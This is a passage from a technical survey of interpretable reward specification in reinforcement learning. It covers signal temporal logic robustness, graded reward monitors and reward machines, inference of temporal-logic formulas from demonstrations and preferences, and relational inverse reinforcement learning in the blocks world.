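Discounted rewards avoid the problem by giving little weight to distant outcomes, but this also distorts the task. If p is one in a million, the agent will reach h so late that the discounted reward is close to zero, and choosing the wrong action barely lowers its return. Under the formula, reaching h after a million steps is as good as reaching it after two.

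The theorem is about the worst case, so how much it matters in practice depends on the environment. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on these environments with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms found good policies, but the number of steps they needed rose steeply as p fell. A guarantee is possible again if the user knows a lower limit for the probabilities or sets a deadline, since "deliver the coffee within 100 steps" is finitary. Deadlines are clumsy in plain LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 parts, so Yang and colleagues recommend languages with shorter notation.

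### Measuring how far a formula is from failing

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals to temporal operators, so "F[0,100] office" means reaching the office within 100 time units. Its basic statements are comparisons such as x > 2, where x is a measured quantity like speed or distance.

STL also has a graded measure called robustness. The robustness of "x > 2" at a given moment is x − 2. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. For "eventually x exceeds 2" on the values 0, 1, 2.5, 1, the calculation is

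$$\max(0-2,\; 1-2,\; 2.5-2,\; 1-2) = \max(-2,\,-1,\,0.5,\,-1) = 0.5$$

The result is positive, so the formula is true and would stay true if every value were up to 0.5 lower. The formula is false on the values 0, 1, 1.5, 1, with a robustness of −0.5. This is better than the −2 for a run that stays at 0, so an algorithm can use robustness to measure progress even while the formula is false.

Minimum and maximum have drawbacks. The robustness of "always x exceeds 2" depends only on the worst moment, so improving the others doesn't change it. The minimum used for "and" can also compare quantities in different units. If a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and 8 degrees from tipping over, the minimum is 0.5, and the robot gets no extra reward for standing more upright.

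An agent needs rewards before the run ends, when the final robustness is still unknown, but a program can compute an interval that contains it. For example, the robustness of "eventually x exceeds 2" is the maximum of x − 2 over the run. If x has been 0 and then 1, the final robustness is at least −1, because later values can't lower the maximum. If x can never be above 5, the robustness is at most 3.

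### Graded reward monitors (November 2025)

Adalat and Belardinelli built reward monitors that give a reward for partial satisfaction at every step. They use LTLf with propositions that take values between 0 and 1, which also removes the problem of units. The value of "not a" is 1 − a, and the other operators use minimum and maximum, as in STL. The user writes a list of weighted formulas, and for each one the monitor gives a reward equal to the formula's current value times its weight.

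For a cart with a pole on top, the formulas were "F G reach_goal" with weight 2 and "G balanced" with weight 4. The value of "balanced" falls from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 when it leans by 0.209 radians (12 degrees). If the pole ever leans by half that angle, "G balanced" adds at most 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the reward at each step for the rest of the episode, even if the pole straightens up.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared these monitors with yes-or-no monitors and with the hand-written reward functions for 12 standard environments. They measured how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over all training episodes. Half of the results are in the table.

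| Environment | Handwritten reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The graded monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in 11 of the 12 environments. The exception, Frozen Lake, contradicts the paper's claim that graded monitors consistently match or outperform the others. On small grids, distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress because it ignores obstacles. The handwritten reward beat the graded monitor in nine environments, though it sometimes used information that the monitors didn't have.

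The largest gain was in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing the tip of a two-part pendulum up to a target height. This gain is hard to interpret because the two monitors differed in more than grading. The graded monitor also had an extra formula that rewarded upward speed, and it gave reaching the goal five times as much weight. For the cart, success was measured by averaging the same "reach_goal" and "balanced" values that the graded monitor rewarded. This gave that monitor an advantage, but it still scored lower than the handwritten reward.

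### Reward machines with signal temporal logic (April 2026)

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) keeps the reward machine small and puts STL formulas on its transitions. The machine describes the stages of the task, and the formulas determine when it moves from one stage to the next. These formulas can refer to the recent past.

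In their first task, an agent on a grid had to pick up a key and open a door. They trained five agents with the machine and five with a standard algorithm on each of seven grid sizes. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, agents with the machine took 27 steps on average and scored 0.98 out of 1. The standard agents took 926 steps and scored 0.20, which fits one success and four complete failures. There was no difference on the 7 by 7 grid. The experiment didn't include an ordinary reward machine, which would probably have done as well because the formulas in this task are as simple as "eventually has key".

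The second task shows better what STL adds. A cart had to move to region A on the left, then to region B on the right and stay there, without dropping its pole. The machine paid 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart had reached A, and 10 while it was in B after that. Some agents went to A and stayed there, collecting 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues described this failure with a formula and ended the episode whenever it became true:

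$$\mathsf{F}_{[100,200]}\,\mathsf{G}_{[0,300]}\,(x < 0)$$

This rule is satisfied if the cart begins a stretch of 300 steps on the left side at some point between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs with the rule reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some of the ten without it levelled off at about 800.

The third task was motorway driving, with formulas for going fast, keeping right and not following other cars too closely. The agent kept right more often when the penalty for staying out of the right-hand lane was higher. There was no comparison with another method.

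### Readability as the task grows

A short formula can have a very large automaton. If a robot has to collect ten objects in any order, the formula is ten short clauses, "F a ∧ F b ∧ ...", but the automaton needs a state for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of objects collected so far. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues give this growth as a reason not to translate whole formulas into reward machines, since the result can obscure the original task. People are better off reading the formula than the automaton, and they can reasonably trust the translation because it follows fixed rules and other programs can check it.

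Formulas get harder to read too, especially when they nest operators. "F G" and "G F" are easy to confuse, and a misplaced bracket can remove the requirement that the coffee comes before the office. A long formula can still be easy to understand. The 100-part formula for "a holds for 100 steps" is tedious to read, but its meaning is obvious.

Weights change what a formula means. If the only reward is a yes-or-no reward for a formula that forbids breaking a plant, the agent gains nothing by breaking one. When several formulas have weights and the agent maximizes the total, it can give up reward from one formula to get more from another. A reader then has to add up the rewards to see what the agent will do, as with the robot that crosses lava to save time. Adalat and Belardinelli treat safety formulas differently. After a violation, the monitor stops all other rewards for the rest of the episode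 and gives a fixed reward that is either zero or negative.

Additions that help training also make the reward harder to read. With potential-based shaping, a reader can ignore the extra terms because they provably don't change which policy is best, although they may still affect what an agent does before it has finished learning. The rule about the cart on the left side has no such guarantee. It describes a mistake that some agents made, and its three numbers suit this cart and these regions. A reader who didn't know the rule's history might well conclude that the left side was dangerous. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues call their combination interpretable, but they didn't test whether anyone else could read one of their machines and predict what the agent would do.

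## Inferring temporal-logic formulas from behaviour and preferences

Many people can perform a task but cannot write it in temporal logic, so researchers have built algorithms that infer the formula from examples. The main difficulty is that many formulas fit any set of examples. Suppose ten recordings show a robot fetching coffee, delivering it and leaving the plants alone. The formula for the coffee task is true of all ten, but so is "F office", and so is "G true" ("always true"), which is true of any behaviour. At the other extreme, a very long formula could describe the ten recordings step by step and be false of everything else.

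Besides fitting the data, the algorithm must therefore measure how easily other behaviour would have satisfied the formula and limit how much detail it adds.

### Counting the steps to skip

Kasenberg and Scheutz score each formula on how well it explains the recordings and on how short it is. The explanation score uses violation cost, which is the smallest number of steps that someone would have to delete from a trajectory to make the formula true, with later steps counting for less:

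$$\text{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_N \sum_{t \in N} \gamma^t$$

N is a set of steps whose removal from the trajectory τ makes the formula φ true, and γ is the discount factor.

For the formula "G p" with γ = 0.9, a trajectory where p is false only at step 2 (counting from 0) has a violation cost of 0.9² = 0.81, because deleting that step is enough to satisfy the formula. The violation cost would be 1 for a single failure at step 0 and about 0.12 for one at step 20. If p is never true, every step must be deleted, and the violation cost is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A yes-or-no test would treat all these trajectories the same.

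"G true" always has a violation cost of 0, so no formula could score better on this measure alone. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore subtract the expected cost for an agent that acts at random, and a lower result is better. If random actions make p true half the time, their expected cost under "G p" is 5, and the trajectory with one failure at step 2 scores 0.81 − 5 = −4.19. This is much better than the score for "G true", which is 0 − 0 = 0.

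These figures are for endless trajectories, but real recordings end. The program treats the demonstrator as acting randomly after that point. If the recording covered only ten steps, this would add 0.9¹⁰ × 5 = 1.74 to its cost. Assuming instead that the demonstrator kept satisfying the formula would make every formula look better than the evidence supports.

The length score is the number of symbols. A genetic algorithm searches only formulas that begin with G. It starts with 100 formulas, recombines and mutates them for 50 generations, and returns the ones that no other formula beats on both scores. The user then has to decide how much additional explanation justifies an extra symbol.

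### Trying and failing

One of the two test environments, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. Trying leads to the good state 1% of the time, and not trying never does. The demonstrator's formula was "G good", so the demonstrator tried at every step but almost always ended up in the bad state.

Violation cost as defined above depends only on the states. "G good" had the same violation cost as "G false", which no trajectory satisfies. The search returned "G false" in 18 of 20 runs and the right formula in the other two.

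Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore tried a second version that uses the demonstrator's actions. It computes the expected violation cost of an agent that keeps choosing among the actions observed in each state. This cost is slightly lower for an agent that always tries than for one that tries half the time, even if neither happens to succeed. With this version, all 20 runs returned "G good".

Some of those runs also returned the formula "at every step, good now or at the next step", which explained the behaviour better than the true formula did (−0.94 against −0.46). This is probably because each lucky success satisfies the looser formula for two steps instead of one. The true formula stayed on the list only because it was shorter.

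In the other environment, CleaningWorld, a robot with a small battery has to vacuum a room. The true formula was "G((X vacuum) U roomClean)", or roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Every run of the search returned "G roomClean" and "G F roomClean" instead, and "G F roomClean" beat the true formula on both scores.

Kasenberg and Scheutz say that "G roomClean" arguably describes the behaviour better, because it is simpler and produces the same trajectories. This is fair for that room, but the formulas would lead to different behaviour if the robot had a mop. The recordings also stop with one unit of dirt left on the floor, so the room is never clean in them. In the version that uses only states, almost all the evidence for "G roomClean" must therefore come from the assumption that the robot acts randomly afterwards, starting from a nearly clean room.

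The method is also slow. CleaningWorld has only 77 states, but a run took over five hours with states alone and about nine hours with actions. It requires the environment's transition probabilities as well. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that an ordinary reward function could express both tasks and that IRL would probably find it faster.

### Choosing clauses from a list

Searching all temporal-logic formulas takes a lot of computation, and most of them are strange. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) restricts the search to formulas built from only three kinds of clause, joined by "and".

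| Clause | Formula | Example from setting a table |
|---|---|---|
| Something always holds | G a | Hands stay away from the centrepiece |
| A subtask gets done | F a | The fork ends up in its place |
| One subtask comes before another | ¬b U a | The large plate goes down before the small one |

The last two kinds can have a condition attached, so that, for example, a fork is required only if the meal needs one. A person lists the possible constraints and subtasks beforehand, and the algorithm infers which clauses belong in the formula.

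Shah and colleagues infer formulas with Bayes' theorem, multiplying each formula's prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that formula. The prior includes each possible clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8. For the order of subtasks, they tried three priors: a single chain containing every subtask, several separate chains, and trees in which a subtask must come before everything below it.

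A demonstration that satisfies a formula with k clauses has a likelihood under that formula proportional to 2ᵏ. The reasoning is that if each clause were a coin toss, behaviour with some other purpose would satisfy all k clauses only once in 2ᵏ times. A formula with five clauses gets 32, one with three gets 8, and "true", which has no clauses, gets 1. Each demonstration that satisfies both the five-clause and the three-clause formula therefore favours the longer one by a factor of four, and ten such demonstrations favour it by a factor of about a million.

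This favours the longest list of clauses that the demonstrations satisfy, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz prefer short formulas. The templates limit the risk of overfitting because they already exclude formulas that describe the demonstrations step by step. When Shah and colleagues instead gave every satisfied formula the same likelihood, the algorithm favoured simple formulas that specified little about the task.

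A demonstration that violates the formula gets a small likelihood instead of zero, so the algorithm can tolerate an occasional mistake by the demonstrator. Shah and colleagues set this likelihood so that one violation cancels out about four demonstrations that fit the formula.

### Recovery rates and extra clauses

In simulations, an agent had to visit several points while avoiding threats. Ten demonstrations were enough for the true formula to rank among the five most probable when there were five points and three had to be visited in a fixed order, and enough for it to be the most probable when the order didn't matter. When four points had to be visited in a fixed order, inference using the prior with separate chains eventually recovered the exact formula, but inference using the prior with trees had not done so after 30 demonstrations. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations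 and about 90 minutes with 50.

For the table-setting task, six people gave 71 demonstrations, and a motion-capture system tracked eight pieces of tableware and the people's wrists. With the prior for separate chains, the true formula was always among the top five. Shah and colleagues measure similarity as the number of clauses that the inferred and true formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. They report over 90% on this measure for the simulated and table-setting tasks in their abstract, but up to 90% in their conclusion.

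With the prior for trees and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula contained an extra rule that the fork goes down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, but people happened to follow it in all but four demonstrations. This is causal confusion again, but here a reader can easily spot the rule and delete it.

Shah and colleagues also applied the method to 24 simulated air-combat exercises, for which an expert judged whether each of three objectives had been achieved. On exercises held out from training, the formulas scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. Recurrent neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48. The comparison is weak because the networks simply predicted the most common outcome and did poorly even on their training data.

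The formulas again contained extra clauses. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft, but the inferred formula also required shooting down 75% of the enemy and releasing the strike aircraft's weapons, which had usually happened in the successful exercises. These clauses would rarely cause errors when the formula was used to judge similar exercises, but if it were used as a reward, they would push an agent to attack when the goal was only to avoid losses. Shah and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a use for inferred formulas, but in their experiments they used the formulas only to judge behaviour.

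### What behaviour cannot reveal

More demonstrations would have removed some of these extra clauses, but even unlimited data may leave several possible answers. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) worked out what an algorithm can recover about a reward machine when it sees the agent's behaviour and the propositions but not the rewards or the machine's state (*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*).

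The coffee robot goes left from cell (4, 6) on its first visit and down on its second, so if its policy depends only on the cell and the machine's state, the machine must have changed state in between. Their method turns every such pair of histories into a constraint that the two must lead to different machine states. A solver then looks for the smallest machine that meets all the constraints, trying one state, then two, and so on. Ordinary IRL then infers the rewards.

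Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one, provided the algorithm knows the policy for long enough histories. It is sufficient for the histories to be as long as the number of environment states times the square of the largest number of machine states allowed. For a grid of 16 cells and a machine with four states, this is 256 steps. In practice, six steps were enough for such a grid, where the agent had to patrol four rooms in order. The solver found six machines, which were identical except for the names of their states.

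In another example, a robot had to stack blocks in arrangement a and then arrangement b, without going through arrangement d. Once it succeeded, it received a reward of 1 at every step. Going through d gave it a reward of 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions could not change its reward, so it acted at random, and its behaviour from then on did not show whether it had succeeded or failed. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states were consistent with the observed behaviour. When Shehab and colleagues limited the machine to three states, only one remained, apart from renamed copies, and it had fewer states than the true machine.

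The smaller machine is fine for reproducing the behaviour, but it presumably merges success and failure into one state, and someone checking it for safety would rather see them separately.

The proof assumes that the algorithm is given the exact probability of each action after each history. Shehab and colleagues leave to future work how many demonstrations it would take to estimate these probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't yet apply to a real set of demonstrations.

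### Asking about one trajectory at a time

The quickest way to choose between two formulas that fit all the examples so far is to ask a person about a trajectory that satisfies only one of them. Someone who knows nothing about temporal logic can say, for example, that a robot failed if it got the coffee only after its last visit to the office, and that answer eliminates "F coffee ∧ F office".

The algorithm in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) learns a temporal-logic formula by asking for labels on trajectories. It starts with ten labelled trajectories and lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels. It then compares its current best guess with each other formula on the list. If the two disagree on some trajectory, the algorithm asks for that trajectory's label and removes every formula that gets it wrong.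 If they agree on every trajectory, they are equivalent, and the algorithm drops the other formula without asking.

The method was tested on 20 formulas with arbitrary trajectories and 16 formulas in four simulated environments, with five runs for each formula. It found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels with arbitrary trajectories, including the initial ten, and 12.5 in the environments. The number of labels grew slowly with the size of the target formula, from 10.6 for size 2 to 20.9 for size 7.

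People would have little trouble giving 20 labels, but the list of formulas gets long. A search up to size 8 could generate 5.1 million formulas, and one run up to size 9 generated 31.4 million, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. That run was still much faster than the nine hours for CleaningWorld, though the tasks are different.

A shortcut that compared the guess with only three rivals before stopping was much less reliable. When it put the rivals with the most similar behaviour first, it succeeded in only 64 of 100 runs with arbitrary trajectories, because the three closest rivals were often the same formula written differently. Testing the final answer on random behaviour didn't always reveal the failures. In the environments, 60 random tests caught only 3 of 135 wrong formulas. Wrong formulas that survived even 300 tests disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random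 trajectories, but an agent training on such a formula could seek out exactly those trajectories.

The algorithm can also ask for hints in ordinary language, such as whether something required is missing. When it used hints to narrow the search, correct ones reduced the number of labels by up to 16%, but wrong ones could exclude the target formula, and success fell to between 54% and 74%. Wrong hints did no harm when the algorithm used hints only to decide which candidate formulas to compare first.

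All these labels came from a program that never made a mistake. A single wrong label from a person would permanently remove the true formula from the list, whereas in the Bayesian method correct labels can outweigh a wrong one. Roy and Huang also gave the algorithm the target formula's size to within one symbol, and they list human users and noisy labels as future work.

Even a perfect result is specific to its environment. In the taxi environment, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them" are equivalent because a taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up, so no question about feasible trajectories could distinguish them. A person who read the shorter formula and reused it in another environment might find that it omits a requirement.

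### Learning weights from preferences

Sometimes people know the rules and disagree only about priorities. Everyone wants a car to keep its distance from the car ahead and from the kerb, but drivers differ on which margin they would rather have more of. Weighted signal temporal logic handles this by keeping the formula fixed and learning a positive weight for each part. The weights multiply the robustness values before the minimum or maximum. If x and y are the two margins, the score for "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" is

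$$\min(w_1 x,\; w_2 y)$$

The algorithm searches for weights that give preferred trajectories higher scores. Positive weights can't change a score's sign, so a trajectory that breaks the rules always ranks below one that follows them, regardless of the preference labels. A reward that adds up weighted formulas does not guarantee this.

Earlier researchers tested this approach in experiments but assumed that the weights could express any preference. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weights often can't. Its example has four trajectories, which might be four drives with these margins to the car ahead and the kerb: A (8, 1/8), B (2, 1/2), C (1/2, 2) and D (1/8, 8). The table keeps the weight for the car ahead at 1.

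| Weight for the kerb | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | B, C, A, D |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | C, B, D, A |

Only the ratio of the weights matters, and varying it from very high to very low produces six of the 24 possible rankings. Karagulle and colleagues count seven, but their list includes two that no weights produce and omits the one in the last row. No weights rank both A and D above both B and C, so the formula can't represent a driver who wants one very large margin and doesn't mind which margin it is.

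The table also shows that a larger weight can make a rule matter less, although the weights are supposed to reflect importance. Raising the kerb's weight to 20 makes its weighted margin too large to be the minimum for B, C or D, so their scores depend only on the car ahead. For trajectories that break both rules, a larger weight makes a rule matter more, because it makes a negative margin more negative.

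Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form can remove the limit. Joining two copies of the rule with "or", each with its own weights, gives a formula that is true of exactly the same drives but can produce all 24 rankings. Joining them with "and" doesn't help, so the number of weights alone doesn't determine which rankings are possible. The paper gives no simple rule for when a rewrite will help.

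Karagulle and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a formula can produce every ranking of a given set of trajectories. The check failed on a robot navigation task with 12 trajectories. The formula might still be able to produce every ranking, because the condition the program checks is sufficient but not necessary. But several of the trajectories were nearly identical, and it would be surprising if changing the formula's weights could put those in any order. The same formula can produce every ranking of some sets of at least 45 signals, but a real robot may not be able to make the movements those signals describe.

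More flexibility can make a formula harder to interpret. If a formula can produce every ranking of the acceptable drives, only its weights show which drives people prefer. A formula that reads "the rule, or the same rule again with different numbers" is also hard to make sense of.

### Who supplies the propositions

All the methods that infer a formula or a machine from behaviour start from propositions that somebody has already chosen and can detect. For the dinner table, Shah and colleagues needed a motion-capture system and tolerances for deciding when each piece was in place. If nobody had defined a proposition for being too close to the centrepiece, no formula could have included a rule against it.

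The choice of propositions can also reveal much of the objective to be inferred. In the air-combat exercises, one of the three objectives was to keep friendly losses to 25% or less, and experts supplied a proposition that becomes false when friendly losses reach 25%. The formulas scored highest on that objective, but the proposition already expressed most of it.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that detectors require expert knowledge and don't come with standard environments. A detector also has to be general enough for many tasks and specific enough for the one at hand. Their symbolic reward machines replace detectors with guards, which are tests on the raw state placed directly on the transitions. For example, a machine could move on when x ≥ 8 and y ≥ 8, rather than when "food" becomes true. Such a guard combines tests much as a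 path in a reward tree does. In their main example, a robot earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting one office, then another, and then returning to its starting point.

The machine can be learned during training. The algorithm begins with a single-state machine and compares its predicted rewards with those the environment gives. When they differ, it saves the trajectory as a counterexample, builds a new machine consistent with all the counterexamples so far, and restarts the agent's training. In one version the user supplies the possible guards, and in the other the algorithm works from templates. Krug and Neider report that their methods matched existing reward-machine methods and outperformed standard reinforcement learning.

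Unlike the other methods in this section, this one needs an environment that already gives the correct reward. The learned machine can explain that programmed reward, but the method can't infer what people want from demonstrations or preferences. The machine's guards are also only as readable as the state they test, so they are easier to understand when the state consists of coordinates than when it consists of camera images.

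A neural network could in principle learn to detect propositions from images while another part of the program learns the automaton, but then nothing would tie the propositions to human concepts. Coffee could be p₁ and the office p₂, or the reverse, and the reward would be the same as long as the automaton matched. The program might also learn a proposition that mixes the coffee machine with the lighting near it. "F(p₁ ∧ F p₂)" would still be a short formula, but a reader would learn only that one unknown thing has to happen before another. To find out what the propositions meant, someone would have to study images that make each one true, as with the convolutional nodes of a DDT.

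## Relational inverse reinforcement learning

A proposition such as "coffee" refers to one particular machine, but many tasks involve a changing number of similar objects. A reward written for five boxes may be useless for six. In 2015, Munzer and colleagues presented an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm whose rewards describe objects by their properties and relations, so the same reward can apply to any number of objects.

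### Blocks, relations and variables

The method was tested in the blocks world, a classic toy problem in which an agent stacks blocks on a floor. A relational representation describes each state by listing the facts that are true in it, such as on(a, b) or clear(a). The blocks world has six kinds of fact, called predicates.

| Predicate | True if |
|---|---|
| on(X, Y) | X lies directly on Y |
| clear(X) | X is a block with nothing on top of it |
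| cube(X), floor(X) | X is a block, or the floor |
| red(X), blue(X) | X has that colour |

The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or move a block X onto Y if X has nothing on it and Y is either the floor or another clear block. In the "stack" task, the reward is 1 when all the blocks form a single tower. In the "unstack" task, it is 1 when every block is on the floor. All other states give a reward of 0.

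An ordinary reward tree or weighted sum needs a fixed list of features. For five blocks, the list could have an entry for each possible "on" fact, with 20 for blocks on blocks and 5 for blocks on the floor. A sixth block adds 11 entries, and the learned reward has no tests or weights for them. These features also treat every block as a special case. Five blocks can form 120 towers, all equally good, but on(a, b) is true in only 24 of them.

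A relational test avoids this by using variables. The test "on(X, Y) and cube(Y)" succeeds if any block lies on any other, however many blocks there are. Tests further down the success branch can refer to the same X and Y, but tests on the failure branch can't, because no such pair exists there. Munzer and colleagues also allow tests that count objects, so "exactly one block is clear" identifies a finished tower of any height.

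The single feature "number of clear blocks" is enough to define the stack task for any number of blocks, so their claim that such generalization would be impossible with fixed features, even specially designed ones, seems too strong. But somebody would have to think of that feature, whereas the relational algorithm can build it from the predicates.

### Learning to imitate the expert

Most IRL methods start with a candidate reward, compute the best policy for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the expert's, and adjust the reward, so they must solve a full reinforcement-learning problem in every round. Most also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Munzer and colleagues started from Cascaded Supervised IRL, a 2013 method that avoids the repeated rounds. It learns to imitate the expert and then calculates a reward that would make the imitation optimal.

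The imitator is a classifier that scores every available action and picks the one with the highest score. Its scores are sums over ten small relational trees, which it learns with a boosting method adapted from Natarajan, Joshi and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation Learning in Relational Domains*. With ψ(s, a) for the score of action a in state s, the probability of choosing a is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\psi(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\psi(s,b)}}$$

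Boosting adds one tree at a time and fits each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If P is the probability that the current model gives an action, the new tree's target is 1 − P for the action the expert took and −P for every other action. For example, if three actions start with a probability of 1/3 each, the next tree should add 2/3 to the score of the expert's action and subtract 1/3 from the other two. The corrections shrink as the probability of the expert's action approaches 1.

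### From scores to rewards

Reinforcement learning has a quantity much like these scores. The action value q(s, a) is the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and an optimal policy always picks the action with the highest value. The algorithm therefore treats the classifier's scores as action values. An action value consists of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, so subtraction gives the reward:

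$$r(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma \max_b q(s',b)$$

In the stack task with γ = 0.9, waiting beside a finished tower gives a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The formula recovers this reward correctly, since 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. Putting the last block on the tower gives no reward at that step but leads to a state with value 10, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The formula is correct here too, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

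The algorithm calculates a reward this way for every recorded step. The demonstrations contain only the expert's choices, so the algorithm also needs a sample of random steps that shows where other actions lead. TILDE, an older program for learning relational decision trees, then fits a single tree to the calculated rewards. This tree is the reward model, and a person can read it without looking at the ten trees in the classifier.

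### Choosing among equivalent rewards

A real classifier's scores won't be as tidy as 10 and 9. It only has to rank the right action first within each state, so its scores may not be comparable between states. The third column of the table shows made-up scores that rank the right action first in both states.

| State | Action | Score | Reward | Shaped score | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
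| Tower finished | Wait | 3.0 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Tower finished | Take the top block off | 2.1 | −1.5 | 9.1 | 1 |
| One block missing | Put it on the tower | 4.0 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 0 |
| One block missing | Wait | 3.1 | −0.5 | 8.1 | 0 |

The rewards calculated from these scores take four different values, and the highest is for placing the last block. Adding 7 to both scores for the finished tower and 5 to both scores for the unfinished one leaves only two rewards, 1 and 0. A tree can now store the reward with a single test of whether exactly one block is clear.

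This is allowed because of the reward-shaping theorem, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. If t(s) is any number that depends only on the state, adding it to the values of all the actions in s can't change which of them is best. The rewards then change as in potential-based shaping for reward machines, with t as the negative of the potential:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + t(s) - \gamma\, t(s')$$

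In the example, placing the last block and then waiting forever returns 4 with the original rewards and 9 with the shaped ones. The difference is the 5 added to the starting state, which is the same for every run that begins there.

Munzer and colleagues use shaping to make the reward easier to store in a tree, not to speed up the agent's learning. Demonstrations can't be used to distinguish between rewards that have the same optimal policies, so the algorithm can pick the simplest. A general-purpose optimizer searches for the values of t that minimize the entropy of the rewards, which is low when the rewards take only a few distinct values. In the table, shaping reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.

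Entropy is only a rough measure of simplicity. Adding 1 to the scores for the finished tower and nothing to the others would also leave two reward values, 0.4 for whatever the expert would do and −0.5 for anything else. This reward function only restates the expert's policy. It has the same entropy as the reward for a finished tower, but in a larger world, storing it would usually take a much bigger tree.

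The learned tree, which copies the policy, is also equivalent to the reward for a single tower only as long as actions keep their effects. The tree assigns a reward to a state and an action without checking the result. If somebody glued a block to the floor, the tree would keep rewarding the old moves, even though the reward for a single tower would still describe the task.

### Results with four to six blocks

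For each experiment, Munzer and colleagues computed an optimal policy for the true reward and used it as the expert. The standard dataset had 300 random single steps and 15 demonstrations, each running from a random state until the expert first waited. The reward tree had a maximum depth of 4. They repeated every experiment 100 times and measured the return, under the true reward, of the best policy for the learned reward as a fraction of the expert's return.

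The algorithm learned both tasks well from this much data, and the shaping step improved performance with every amount of data tested. The algorithm was then trained on four, five or six blocks and tested on the other sizes. The stack reward transferred with almost no loss, but the unstack reward did clearly worse on sizes it hadn't been trained on.

They found the cause by reading the learned rewards. Most of the unstack trees contained one of two rules, which gave a high reward either when a certain number of blocks were clear or when no block lay on another. Both rules are correct for the number of blocks in training. This table shows what happens to a rule learned from five blocks, assuming that the count means "at least five".

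| Situation | Clear blocks | "At least five clear" | "No block on a block" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks, all on the floor | 5 | reward | reward |
| 6 blocks, all on the floor | 6 | reward | reward |
| 6 blocks, one on top of another | 5 | reward | no reward |
| 4 blocks, all on the floor | 4 | no reward | reward |

With six blocks, an agent with the counting rule can stop while two are still stacked. With four, it can never earn the reward. More demonstrations with five blocks wouldn't help, because the expert behaves identically under both rules. The misalignment is silent because the agent does the task perfectly until the number of blocks changes.

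Training on a mix of four-block and five-block demonstrations solved the problem. "At least four clear" is wrong for five blocks with one pair stacked, and "at least five clear" is impossible with four blocks, so no single count fits both sizes. The reward learned from the mix transferred to six blocks. The fix was easy because Munzer and colleagues knew which property of the world would vary. With a real task, people might not think to vary the right property, though they could still notice a suspicious number in the tree.

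The baseline in these tests, direct imitation, transferred between sizes as well as the learned reward did. Munzer and colleagues attribute this to the relational representation, which both methods share. The results therefore support using a relational representation, but they give no reason to learn a reward instead of a policy.

### Fifteen blocks and an immovable one

Five blocks have 501 arrangements and fifteen have about 66 trillion. On fifteen blocks, Munzer and colleagues used a measure that required less computation. They counted the states in which every action that looked best under the learned reward was also best for the expert, assuming the agent followed the expert's policy after that action.

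| Method | Stack | Unstack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation, trained on 15 blocks | about 80% | perfect |
| Learned reward, trained on 15 blocks | at most 85% | about 85% |
| Learned reward, trained on 4 and 5 blocks, tree depth 2 | over 98% | over 98% |

Training on the small worlds worked better than training on the large one. The classifier represented the action values for stacking fifteen blocks poorly, and errors in its scores carry over into the rewards. Limiting the tree to a depth of 2 helped only if the classifier was accurate, because otherwise the limit cut off important parts of the reward. When a planning program used the rewards learned from the small worlds to choose moves with fifteen blocks, more than 95% of its plans reached the goal within 40 steps and stayed there for at least four steps.

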